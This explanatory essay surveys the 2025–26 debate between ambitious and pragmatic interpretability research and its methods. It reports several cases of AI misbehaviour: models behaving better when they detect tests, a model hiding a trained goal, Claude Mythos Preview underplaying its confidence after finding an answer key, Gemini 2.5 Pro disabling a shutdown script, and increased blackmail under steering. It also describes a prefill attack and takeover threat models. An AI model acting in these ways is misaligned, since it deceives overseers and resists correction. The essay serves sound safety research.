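# Ambitious and pragmatic approaches to AI safety research, and the case for high-risk, high-payoff interpretability

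## What the disagreement is about

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Many researchers work on it because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how much of a network people must understand to prevent one. Some want to understand networks completely. Others think that goal is too distant and expect to reduce more risk with partial understanding, simple tools and constant checks against today's models. AI safety researchers in general disagree in a similar way about whether to pursue long shots at solving the problem or limited improvements they can make now. The disagreement within interpretability became public in December 2025.

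### Networks and tests

A neural network is a long calculation. A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through layers of simulated neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. It then passes the resulting number, called an *activation*, to the next layer. The final layer produces a score for every word (or piece of a word) that could come next. The largest models have trillions of weights, which stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

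Engineers start with random weights, run the network on enormous amounts of text, and use an algorithm to repeatedly adjust each weight so that the predictions get slightly better. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of answers the developers want. The strategies the network learns are inscrutable to its developers, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says of the company's own Claude models. An engineer can print out every weight and activation and still not know how the model does most of what it does.

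Developers judge a model mainly by its behaviour. They put it in situations where lying or cheating would benefit it, and count how often it does either. A good score shows that the model behaved well in those situations but not why it did, and the reason affects what the model will do in situations that nobody tried.

Asking a model for its reasons does not help much. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but researchers found that the network had used two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that worked out the last digit. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of getting high ratings from the flawed scoring models that developers use in training. The variant tended not to reveal this goal in conversation, but researchers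 found traces of it in the model's activations.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that the rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour in pursuit of aims its developers do not want, had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at telling when it was in a test, a skill researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and in tests it chose the most ethical action available. The result therefore reflected this skill more than the model's aims.

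*Returning to ARC*, a post by the returning executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, explains why the problem could get worse with stronger systems. If training happened to produce a capable AI whose only goal was to be used as widely as possible, that AI would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Training would then reinforce the goal along with the good behaviour, and more training might make the system more capable without correcting the goal.

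### The risk

The catastrophe these researchers have in mind is usually a loss of control over AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition from Bengio and colleagues' report, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Roughly, a *catastrophic* risk is one of harm on a very large scale, and an *existential* risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or would permanently ruin its prospects. Permanent loss of control would not have to mean extinction, and the same paper also counts futures in which people survive at the margins of a world they no longer run and cannot regain control of.

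AI could do great harm without being misaligned. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes misalignment from misuse, where people do harm with AI, and from structural risks. It also points out that people could lose control in ways that have little to do with misalignment. The interpretability dispute is mostly about misalignment, because that is where it is most dangerous to know what a model does in a test but not why. The usual argument is that companies build systems that can plan and act on their own, but training fails to give those systems exactly the aims the developers intended. Staying in operation is useful for almost any aim, so a capable system with the wrong aims has a reason to resist correction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several versions of this argument, including one by Aguirre, who sees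 the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

*Returning to ARC* puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 20 to 30%, though this is only one informed person's guess. By its account, there is no great conceptual gap between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to earn reward in training and a much more capable model that would try to take over a government. Someone who finds the whole scenario far-fetched will care less about how the dispute is resolved, though it would still be odd not to care whether a widely used system behaves well for the right reasons.

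### A working vocabulary

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features that activate when a prompt involves Texas. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activates features for Dallas being in Texas, which feed into features for Austin being the capital of Texas. Anthropic's researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A model that had memorised the answer to the whole question would have no intermediate step to change.

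Researchers have mostly not found the convenient arrangement in which each neuron in a language model stands for one feature. A guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so an observer learns very little from neuron 1 alone. Three neurons represent only three concepts this way, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and a network with tens of thousands of neurons can represent millions. In this arrangement, called *superposition*, the network stores more features than it has neurons, and single neurons respond to unrelated things.

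A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If *x* is the list of activations at some point in the model, the SAE looks for an approximation

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

in which each *d* is a direction from the dictionary, each *f* is the strength of that feature on this input, and nearly all the *f*s are zero. In an early application to a model with 512 neurons, one of the resulting features seemed to stand for God, although such features later proved a good deal vaguer than their labels.

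A *probe* is a simpler tool, a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property they have chosen in advance. To build one for cats, they can record the activations on many texts about cats, average them, and check whether the activations on a new text point in a similar direction. Anthropic used a probe of this kind to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and found it in 8 to 17% of cases, according to Astral Codex Ten. But probes can be misleading. A vision network that recognises dogs has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in an earlier layer than its detector for a dog's head. A probe on the earlier layer will seem to find a dog detector, although strictly speaking the network doesn't have one until the later layer.

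A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour, whereas a probe only reads the activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how Anthropic's researchers made one for Sonnet 4.5. They took the model's activations on a prompt saying roughly that it was in a test, subtracted its activations on a prompt saying roughly that it was talking to a real user, and treated the difference as the direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction during the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

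The 8% is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate. The steering only partly suppressed evaluation awareness, and the change in behaviour may have come from a side effect of altering the activations rather than from the loss of that awareness. Still, the original zero was clearly wrong, and the researchers discovered this with a method that can be explained in one sentence and requires almost no understanding of how Sonnet 4.5 works. Both sides of the dispute have to account for this result.

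### The original ambition

The field had set out to do much more. Chris Olah of Anthropic described the plan in an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Researchers would reverse-engineer networks from the bottom up by identifying the features, working out the circuits that connect them, and building an account of the whole model from those parts. Olah defended this slow approach on the grounds that people easily fool themselves about networks. Anyone who starts from a plausible guess about a model will find evidence for it, because so many things inside the model are correlated (the dog detector above is his example). A claim about a small enough circuit, by contrast, becomes a matter of mathematical reasoning, and he hoped that with enough effort people could break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits.

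He expected researchers to use circuits as programmers use machine instructions, which they seldom think in but can examine when they need to check something. He did not expect anyone to read a large model circuit by circuit. He hoped that the features, though very numerous, would turn out to be organised. In vision networks, features often come in families, such as the same detector at many different angles, and researchers had seen hints of this in language models too. If most features belong to families, a person might learn the families and look up the members.

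Olah wanted to be able to make strong safety claims, such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally measures average performance on the kinds of input a model has already encountered. An average can't justify a claim of "never", which covers the worst case and inputs unlike any that came before. He thought a complete set of features might give researchers something to go through item by item, and so some way to account for everything the model could do. This required solving superposition and then scaling the methods up to large models. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought it had a significant chance of failure.

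He also gave a motive unrelated to safety. He thought neural networks contained something beautiful that would be worth studying even in a world with less to worry about.

### The exchange of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had given up this ambition as its own goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with what it had learned. It argues that interpretability researchers should pick problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, turns out well. It also wants them to try the simplest methods first and measure their progress on concrete tasks with today's models. The team considers partial understanding enough for useful work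 and sees complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

Nanda described the change of course more bluntly in a talk the next day. He said that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for Sonnet 4.5, and that a subtraction had worked instead.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered on 5 December with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that the field should still aim to understand fully how neural networks work, because this would show what a model is doing when its behaviour doesn't settle the question, and would be more likely to stay useful when future systems look very different. He grants that the goal may be impossible, but thinks research should pursue risky goals when the payoff is large enough, and he considers this payoff among the largest.

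The disagreement is not between two companies. Gao wrote in a comment under the post that it was his personal opinion and did not necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team. The two camps were also in contact. Gao thanked Nanda and Jack Lindsey for comments on a draft, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic had done the steering work that Nanda admired.

David Bau (2025) responded to Nanda's post in *In Defense of Curiosity*, a short talk at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), held on Sunday 7 December at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. He published the talk two days later. In it, he describes how the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, had learned by around 1600 to grind fine glass into spectacles, his example of pragmatic work and its great value. Galileo then ground Murano glass for a telescope, showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and pointed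 it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look. A reader objected that Galileo had been working on the great questions of his day and was hardly idling, and Bau agreed and revised the text.

Bau does not belong clearly to either side. He divides interpretability into work on detecting deception by models, helping people learn from AI and keep up with it, and understanding what thinking is. He considers the second the most important and most neglected, but he used his talk to defend the third. He justifies long-term science by curiosity, while Gao justifies it by its payoff for safety, and a person could accept either argument without the other.

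The argument continued after the conference. On 18 December, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* said each position was partly right but incomplete, and proposed training specialised AI assistants to do the interpreting. In the summer of 2026, ARC's returning director committed his organisation to finding mechanistic explanations of how networks behave, and called this an ambitious bet that the safety community was undervaluing.

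The disagreement is about whether complete understanding of a network is possible, whether it is needed, and whether pursuing it is the best use of the next researcher. On the first question, Gao is unsure, the DeepMind team says it cannot rule out complete understanding, and the first commenter under Gao's post thought it unattainable because no person can hold all the detail that a model has absorbed. On the second, the DeepMind team takes the Sonnet 4.5 case as evidence that complete understanding is not needed, at least for doing something useful, while Gao worries that a fix nobody understands can stop working without warning. On the third, the DeepMind team argues that one more person entering the field would probably do more good on tasks with a measurable link to safety, though it does not ask anyone to shut down ambitious work.

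## What makes a research programme ambitious or pragmatic

A researcher makes at least four choices that people in this dispute treat as one when they call work "ambitious" or "pragmatic". The researcher can aim for complete or partial understanding of a network. They can accept a long wait for a payoff or insist on a short one. They can count new understanding as progress, or only better performance on some task. And they can commit to one kind of method or use whatever works. Researchers who want complete understanding also tend to be patient and to value explanations for their own sake, so the two words are usually enough to describe their approach. But some of the field's best-known work is ambitious in one respect and pragmatic in another.

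### The four choices

Gao's *goal* is to understand networks fully. He admits in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that nobody has a watertight definition of this, so for now it serves more as a direction than as a definite endpoint. The DeepMind team expects to stop much earlier. A footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes networks as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. The team thinks interpretability's successes so far came from the legible part. It is content to study that part and ignore or bound the rest, even if its understanding never becomes complete.

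The two sides are closer than their reputations suggest on *how soon research should be useful*, and some projects would satisfy both. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that is useful in two to five, because it thinks AGI could arrive that soon. One of Gao's supporters commented under his post that an ambitious agenda should count as promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, perhaps including a lot of labour from AI systems.

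How soon research brings benefits is a separate question from how soon researchers can tell whether it is working. Gao's work on small models may take many years to make any large model safer, but he can measure now whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behaviour. The DeepMind team cares about both timescales and argues for each separately. It says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and researchers who can check each step get further for the same effort.

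The sides differ most over what counts as progress. Gao counts a simpler or more faithful explanation as progress in itself. The DeepMind team thinks people should judge ambitious reverse-engineering like everything else, by what it achieves on tasks, and expects this to be one of its more controversial opinions. The team had spent months improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody could say how a small improvement short of that was useful.

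A task can also test understanding, which narrows the gap between ambitious and pragmatic research. In one of the team's examples, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. The task can be as simple as making one prediction, such as that a small change to the prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. The team wants the prediction to be about something that can be described without interpretability terms. It therefore gives little weight to a claim that an SAE feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent evaluation awareness, and more to the finding that steering with a vector made from evaluation-related prompts makes a model blackmail people more often.

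The last choice is the *method*. A researcher can decide in advance to explain a network through its circuits, or can try methods in order of effort, starting with the easiest. The DeepMind team recommends the second approach, which it calls *method minimalism*. Under this approach, researchers start with prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers), and design something new only when these fail. The team says it shares the field's bias towards fancy techniques, so the advice is partly for itself. Committing to one method can still be reasonable. Someone who expects the simpler tools to fail on future systems has a reason to develop a harder one before it outperforms them on any task.

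### From "and" to "or"

The DeepMind team uses "mechanistic" for work on a model's internals and "interpretability" for work on understanding or explaining its behaviour. A piece of research can have both properties, only one, or neither, so the team's table has four cells.

| | To understand or explain a model | For any other purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | Mechanistic interpretability (such as tracing a circuit) | Model internals (such as steering) |
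| **Black-box** | Black-box interpretability (such as reading a chain of thought) | Standard machine learning (such as training for better performance) |

White-box methods use a model's weights and activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, including any chain of thought.

The steering of Sonnet 4.5 belongs in the cell for model internals, because Anthropic's researchers altered activations mainly to control the model and learned little about how it worked. Probes used to monitor for misuse belong there too. The team's investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of black-box interpretability, because the researchers found and tested an explanation of the model's behaviour without looking at its activations. Gemini was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers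 read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, after which Gemini always complied.

The team used to work only on research that was both mechanistic and interpretability, the top-left cell. It now works on research that is either or both, which covers three of the four cells. It changed mainly because methods from the two neighbouring cells did better than it had expected. For instance, the best available way to get secret knowledge out of a model turned out to be a prefill attack, in which researchers write the first words of the model's answer ("My secret is") and let it continue. The team also no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous. It says its new programme is not really mechanistic interpretability and it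 doesn't much mind what people call it.

The team made this widening at about the same time as it gave up on complete understanding, but the two decisions are separate. The table doesn't cover how complete an explanation should be or how long researchers should wait for it, so a researcher could work entirely in the top-left cell and produce only small, partial explanations with quick uses.

Some newer tools don't fit neatly into the table. An *activation verbalizer* is a second AI model trained to read the first model's activations and describe them in plain English. *The Story So Far*, the Astral Codex Ten guide, recounts a case in which Claude Mythos Preview came across the answer key to its own test. According to the verbalizer, the model decided to give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious. This explanation is very useful, and it draws on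 information from inside the network. But the verbalizer is itself a black box, and it tends to guess when it lacks the information. A reader who wants to trust the explanation needs to know that the tool is white-box in where it gets its information but black-box in how it reaches its conclusions.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses such tools as evidence against the whole hybrid approach. According to the post, interpretability research can be judged by how much understanding it produces or by how much it improves a chosen metric, and researchers who try to meet both standards soon pursue only the second. Working with a model's internals takes extra work, but their methods have to compete with black-box methods that don't require it. The projects that survive are the ones that beat the baseline, regardless of what anyone learned from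 them. The post concludes that researchers should commit, at least to some extent, to one standard or the other.

The DeepMind team has a partial answer. It distinguishes projects that contribute a method from projects that contribute understanding, and it mainly requires the former to be compared with baselines. Projects that contribute understanding only have to make nontrivial predictions that turn out to be correct. But the team also says that the contributions that matter for safety are mostly methods, since facts about today's models will seldom apply directly to future ones. Most projects will therefore still have to compete on the metric, so the worry about the scoreboards seems fair as a warning. It is weaker as an argument for choosing a side, because a correct prediction about behaviour counts on both scoreboards.

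### Political, engineering and scientific work

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, divides the field differently. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he complained that his generation of safety researchers had become "marginalist". He later regretted the word because it mixed two complaints, and he sorted the work into three kinds.

Some safety research no longer tries to make models more aligned, and its effects are mainly political. Ngo's examples include tests for dangerous capabilities, frightening demonstrations, and *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Other research does try to make models more aligned, but takes an engineering approach. Ngo put nearly everything on another participant's list in this group, including the monitoring of chains of thought and *AI control*, the design of safeguards meant to work even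 if a model is working against them. He wants more of a third kind, which takes a scientific approach. Two signs of it, he said, are that the work could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it succeeds, people will know in advance that it has.

Ngo thinks ambitious interpretability was an attempt at science. He regards pragmatic interpretability as nominally engineering, but suspects that much of it may end up as political work. For example, a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests could become one stage in a process for fixing them, or it could drift into producing better evidence to convince politicians and the heads of AI companies. He added that pragmatic interpretability was not a central example of what he was complaining about.

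In an earlier post, *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) says that engineering aims mainly to make things work and science mainly to understand how they work. Plenty of scientific work on neural networks only helps people train them more efficiently, so he narrows his focus to the study of a model's *cognition*, as opposed to its behaviour. He compares machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists thought that only outward behaviour was a fit subject for science. Psychologists eventually gave up that view, partly because Noam Chomsky argued that learned responses could not explain how people handle sentences they have never met before. Ngo expects something similar with AI. He thinks that once a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, it becomes hard to predict without some account of what is going on inside it.

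In the same post, Ngo also sorts research by the cases it addresses, from average performance to worst-case failures, which are rare and happen mainly when a model predicts they will go unnoticed. He groups mechanistic interpretability with the study of cognition, but puts it in a column between the average case and the worst.

Ngo's boundaries have shifted, and people can evidently disagree about what is ambitious even when they agree on what somebody is doing. In 2024 he listed AI control as a science of behaviour, but in 2025 he included it in a list that he assigned almost entirely to engineering, though he allowed that most items on that list could have scientific versions. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who was arguing with him about whether engineering work lowers risk, pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes a great deal of what universities call science. Daniel Kokotajlo was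 surprised that Ngo had put his forecasting among the marginalist examples, since he thought of his plans for the world as very ambitious. Ngo replied that in politics he reserves the word "ambitious" for people who try to change the system itself.

### Cases that don't sort easily

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a DeepMind team, describes how Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, then a five-person team, works. The researchers pick an interesting question or an odd behaviour and try everything on it (features, probes, steering, prefilled answers) until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too early. Even the steering of Sonnet 4.5, which the DeepMind team holds up as an example of pragmatic research, began when someone wondered what would happen if they made the model think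 it was in real use. The steering made the model misbehave more often, but this was informative only if nobody had tuned the method to produce it, so aiming for a higher rate of misbehaviour would have been a mistake.

The DeepMind team's other example was a project that began with the question "What is the Assistant?", the helpful character that a chatbot normally plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a definite goal. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, report the results in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three language models play 275 characters, among them an oracle, a gamer and a hive. For each character, they combined five different instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They then averaged the activations over the answers in which the model had taken on the role, which gave a direction for each role, and looked for the line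 along which the roles differed most.

In all three models, that line ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The roles fell in almost the same order in each model, with correlations above 0.92, and the ordinary Assistant was close to the sober end. The researchers then defined an *Assistant Axis* more directly, as the model's average activations when it answered as itself minus the average over all the characters it had fully adopted.

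Lu and colleagues had nothing to test on a task until then. They found that coding questions kept a model near its usual place on the axis, while users who were emotionally vulnerable or pressed it to reflect on its own workings tended to make it drift away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers kept the model's activations within their normal range along the axis, it behaved better in that conversation. They report that this *activation capping* reduced harmful or bizarre answers in general without making the models less capable.

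This project was pragmatic in that it aimed at partial understanding, used whatever methods were available and ended with a practical result. But for most of the project, the researchers were trying to understand something without a task to measure their progress against. The DeepMind team normally allows about two weeks for exploration, with one extension at most, and then expects a task. This project ran for a month or two without a clear goal, so it might have been stopped under that rule. The team itself says the researchers might have got nowhere if they had looked for tasks from the start.

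It attributes the exception to Lindsey's access to new, barely studied models and his team's unusually good taste in problems, and doubts that many readers have either. Access can't explain this case, though, because the three models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. The remaining explanations are taste, which is hard to assess in advance, and perhaps luck.

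*Circuit tracing*, the Anthropic method behind the Dallas and Austin example, can serve both ambitious and pragmatic research. Researchers replace parts of a large model with a more readable approximation and trace how its features influence one another on a single prompt. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao lists the method as a route to full understanding that gives up some rigour so that it can work on the largest models. His own group instead explains small models thoroughly, hoping that what it learns will help with bigger ones. The DeepMind team thinks circuit tracing should be a standard tool for researchers who already have the components and can easily produce the diagrams. They can use it to find out why a model gave a strange answer without first settling whether the method will ever lead to a complete account of the model.

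A complex method could also perform best on a practical task. The DeepMind team says it would be delighted if years of reverse-engineering produced an elaborate lie detector that beat every simple probe. It says the same of methods from *singular learning theory*, a mathematical approach to how networks learn and generalise. Method minimalism means using the simplest method that works, which is sometimes a complicated one. The team adds that complicated methods are often too expensive for everyday use on frontier models, so a fair test would have to take scale into account. In its view, whether work is pragmatic depends mainly on how people judge the result. A researcher can pursue full reverse-engineering and satisfy the team, provided there is some way to show that the insights are true and important.

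A programme can also stop fitting the label "ambitious" if it lowers its goal. The first commenter under Gao's post thought it was unclear why anyone should still call the work ambitious if its supporters settled for answers that were merely more reliable than those from pragmatic methods.

### Two ambitious programmes outside interpretability

Agent foundations is an attempt to work out in general terms what it means for a system to be an agent, with beliefs and goals that it acts on. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes the mission of Dovetail, a research group that hopes to understand AI agents through foundational mathematics. The work need not start from any particular network.

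Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, calls the field "not really math, not really science". Mathematicians can derive theorems from axioms that correspond to nothing in the world, but a theory of agents has to be true of real agents. Scientists start from observations and look for a simple theory that fits them and predicts new ones, but the agents that matter most for safety don't exist yet. Altair has trouble imagining how experiments would bear on his work. Some readers of his post found this alarming, since experiments are the usual way to find out whether mathematics describes anything real. Others pointed to Alan Turing, who worked out what computation was before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

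To succeed, these researchers would have to define agency precisely enough to prove how very capable agents behave, and then show that the systems companies train fit the definition. Sceptics say that nobody has yet connected idealised agents to real ones in this way. Gao's programme looks almost cautious by comparison, because he can check his explanations against real networks.

*Guaranteed-safe AI* is a family of proposals for systems with something close to a proof of safety. Its supporters would have to build a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI can affect, and define harmful outcomes in the same mathematical language. They would also need a verifier, a program that checks whether the AI's actions can lead to any of those outcomes. Ngo considers formal verification a more principled way to deal with worst-case behaviour than hunting for failures one at a time, but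 says in *Defining alignment research* that specifying or verifying any non-trivial property would take significant research breakthroughs. The proof would also depend on the accuracy of the world model. If the model left out some way in which a chemical could hurt people, the verifier might approve a plan that poisoned them.

Some AI safety programmes use a verifier that checks what an AI proposes to do without examining the network that proposed it. Such a programme is extremely ambitious about safety, though it doesn't involve studying how neural networks work. Within interpretability, the ambitious goal is to understand networks completely, but people elsewhere in AI safety can be just as ambitious without pursuing that goal.

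### What the two sides share

The DeepMind team still considers reverse-engineering one of several approaches worth trying. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it agrees that some researchers in the field should ideally do basic science out of curiosity, though its members disagree about how much priority this work deserves. It also concedes that such research may produce the most important insights, and that strict time limits may cause researchers to miss some of them.

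Gao agrees that research needs empirical feedback. He thinks open-ended exploration produces a disproportionate share of breakthroughs, but that a field is in trouble if it can't measure how good its work is. His measures concern explanations, while the DeepMind team's concern tasks, so they could still disagree about whether the same result was progress. He isn't bothered by the lack of an exact definition of full understanding. He points out that AGI is also hard to define, yet the people building more capable systems have made very rapid progress by improving on imperfect metrics.

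The first commenter under Gao's post was sceptical but liked most of the ambitious agendas and definitely wanted them in the portfolio. To the commenter, they seemed especially likely to give researchers new abilities, and many looked more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different future systems. The commenter thought it quite plausible that there was little disagreement about what to do, and mostly disliked hearing how good it would be to have something that was probably impossible.

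## What it would mean to understand a network completely

Whether people can fully understand a neural network depends on what "full understanding" means. The first commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* considered three possible meanings and found all three unsatisfactory.

Understanding a network completely might mean that one person can answer any question about it without relying on another system. The commenter thinks this is impossible because nobody could hold all the detail in their head. A model that can discuss Portuguese tax law and sheep farming must have learned something about each, and the person would need to know how the network stores and uses everything it has learned.

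A weaker definition gives the person unlimited time to answer each question, so they can look up the relevant details and ignore the rest. But they can't know in advance which details are relevant. Suppose the question is whether a model ever lies about its aims. Even after finding the parts that normally produce honest answers, the person would have to examine the rest of the network to show that nothing overrides those parts in some unusual situation. The commenter concludes that this goal is unattainable too. The argument seems a little hasty, since people can check a long proof a page at a time without holding all of it in their heads. In practice, though, a person checking one weight per second would need more than 30,000 years to check a trillion weights.

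The weakest definition requires only answers that are much better supported than those from pragmatic methods, even if they fall short of proof. The commenter used to be more optimistic about meeting it, but now thinks that some properties of real networks make this hard. One is *self-repair*. When researchers disable a component, later components often make up for the loss, so the component seems to matter less than it does. Another is the presence of *negative heads*, components that lower the score of an answer that other parts of the network promote.

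The commenter's complaint about the word "ambitious" is fair, because pragmatic researchers also want well-supported answers. But a pragmatic researcher can stop once an explanation is good enough for the task, while Gao and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to keep going until the explanation leaves out almost nothing. They have proposed several ways to measure how much an explanation leaves out.

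### Replacing parts of the network

Gao's tests all work in roughly the same way. Researchers replace some of the network's activations with the values they should have if the explanation is right, and check whether the network still performs as well. If it performs worse, they have missed something.

To test an explanation of a feature, researchers start with a description such as "active when the text mentions Texas". A person or, often, another language model uses only the description and the text to estimate how active the feature will be at each word. The researchers then replace the real activations with these estimates and let the network finish its calculation. A vague description leads to bad estimates, which make the network worse at predicting the next word.

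To test a circuit, researchers can *ablate*, or disable, everything outside it. In *mean ablation*, they fix each outside component at its average activation over a set of inputs, and the choice of inputs matters. Suppose a circuit is supposed to choose between "he" and "she." If researchers average only over sentences that call for this choice, the fixed components still carry the information that a pronoun comes next, so the circuit works with information that the explanation doesn't account for. Averaging over all the kinds of text in the training data removes most of this information. Gao's group used that stricter version in its recent work on sparse circuits.

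He considers *causal scrubbing* stricter still. Researchers first make a claim about what information each part of the network passes on. They then replace each part's activations with its activations on another input, chosen at random from those that should make no difference if the claim is true. In the earlier example about Dallas, they might claim that a group of components passes on only which state the city is in. They could record those components' activations on a question about Houston and insert them while the network answers the question about Dallas. The answer should still be Austin. If it changes, the components were passing on something else as well. A full test makes such swaps throughout the network at once, including in all the parts the researchers called irrelevant.

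None of these tests is conclusive, but Gao doesn't think that is what holds the field back. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones to see any progress. Someone who adopts a stricter test may do a lot of extra work for a circuit that looks no more impressive than an older one, so Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

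Researchers usually run these tests on a sample of inputs and compare average performance. An explanation could therefore pass while omitting a mechanism that operates once in a billion inputs. A mathematician who commented under Gao's post raised the related possibility that researchers might divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and explain the network's behaviour in each one, but never find an explanation that holds everywhere. It isn't obvious whether that would count as full understanding or be enough for safety.

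### Predicting behaviour without running the network

ARC's definition doesn't require any person to understand anything. *Competing with sampling*, ARC's 2025 post about its research plan, defines an explanation as a piece of formal writing that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm uses the explanation to predict how the network will behave. This avoids the limits of human memory, but by the commenter's standards it is cheating, because the person has handed the question to another system. In *AlgZoo*, ARC accepts that its approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

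The prediction is a *mechanistic estimate*, an estimate of the network's average behaviour that the algorithm deduces from the network's structure, without running it on samples. If a network has to choose between ten answers, 10% is a very crude mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. A better explanation should lead to a better estimate. ARC judges an estimate by comparing it with the obvious alternative, which is to run the network on random inputs and count how often it is right.

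Let *M*(*x*) be 1 if the network gets the input *x* right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The network's accuracy is the average of *M*(*x*) over all the inputs it might receive, which mathematicians write as E[*M*(*x*)]. Anyone can estimate this by trying *n* random inputs and taking the proportion of right answers. The expected squared error of the result is

σ²/*n*

where σ² is the variance of *M*(*x*), a measure of how much the outcome differs from one input to the next. For a network that is right 95% of the time, σ² is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. With 10,000 samples, the expected squared error is 0.00000475. Its square root, the *standard error*, is about 0.0022, so the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. To reduce that to 0.02 points, someone would need a million samples.

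ARC wants mechanistic estimates whose expected squared error is no larger than σ²/*n*, using about as much computation as *n* runs of the network. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this is always possible, given a suitable explanation that is not much longer than the network's list of weights. ARC hopes to do far better than sampling in many cases, but it doesn't expect to every time. Some of what a network does may result from accidents in its weights that have no underlying reason, and the only way to learn about those is to check.

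The estimate has to be a deduction. ARC has no formal definition of this, but it gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but the output turns out to be 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. Someone sampling would conclude that the output is nearly always 1. A mechanistic estimator is allowed to count only the hundred inputs it has checked, because the analysis gives no reason why the others should be similar. If there are billions of possible inputs, its estimate stays very close to 0, which is badly wrong if the output really is always 1. ARC believes that in such a case there is a short explanation of why the output is always 1, and that an estimator given this explanation would get the right answer. Sampling is hard to compete with because random samples are representative even when nobody can explain the outputs.

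One easy way to cheat is to write the network's accuracy into the explanation. ARC rules this out by requiring good estimates, on average, for questions drawn at random from a large family of related ones, too many for a short explanation to list the answers. The explanation must also be possible to find. A stronger version of the conjecture is that an algorithm could build one during training, by following how the network's structure develops, with about as much computation as the training itself. This would roughly double the computation needed to train a model, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

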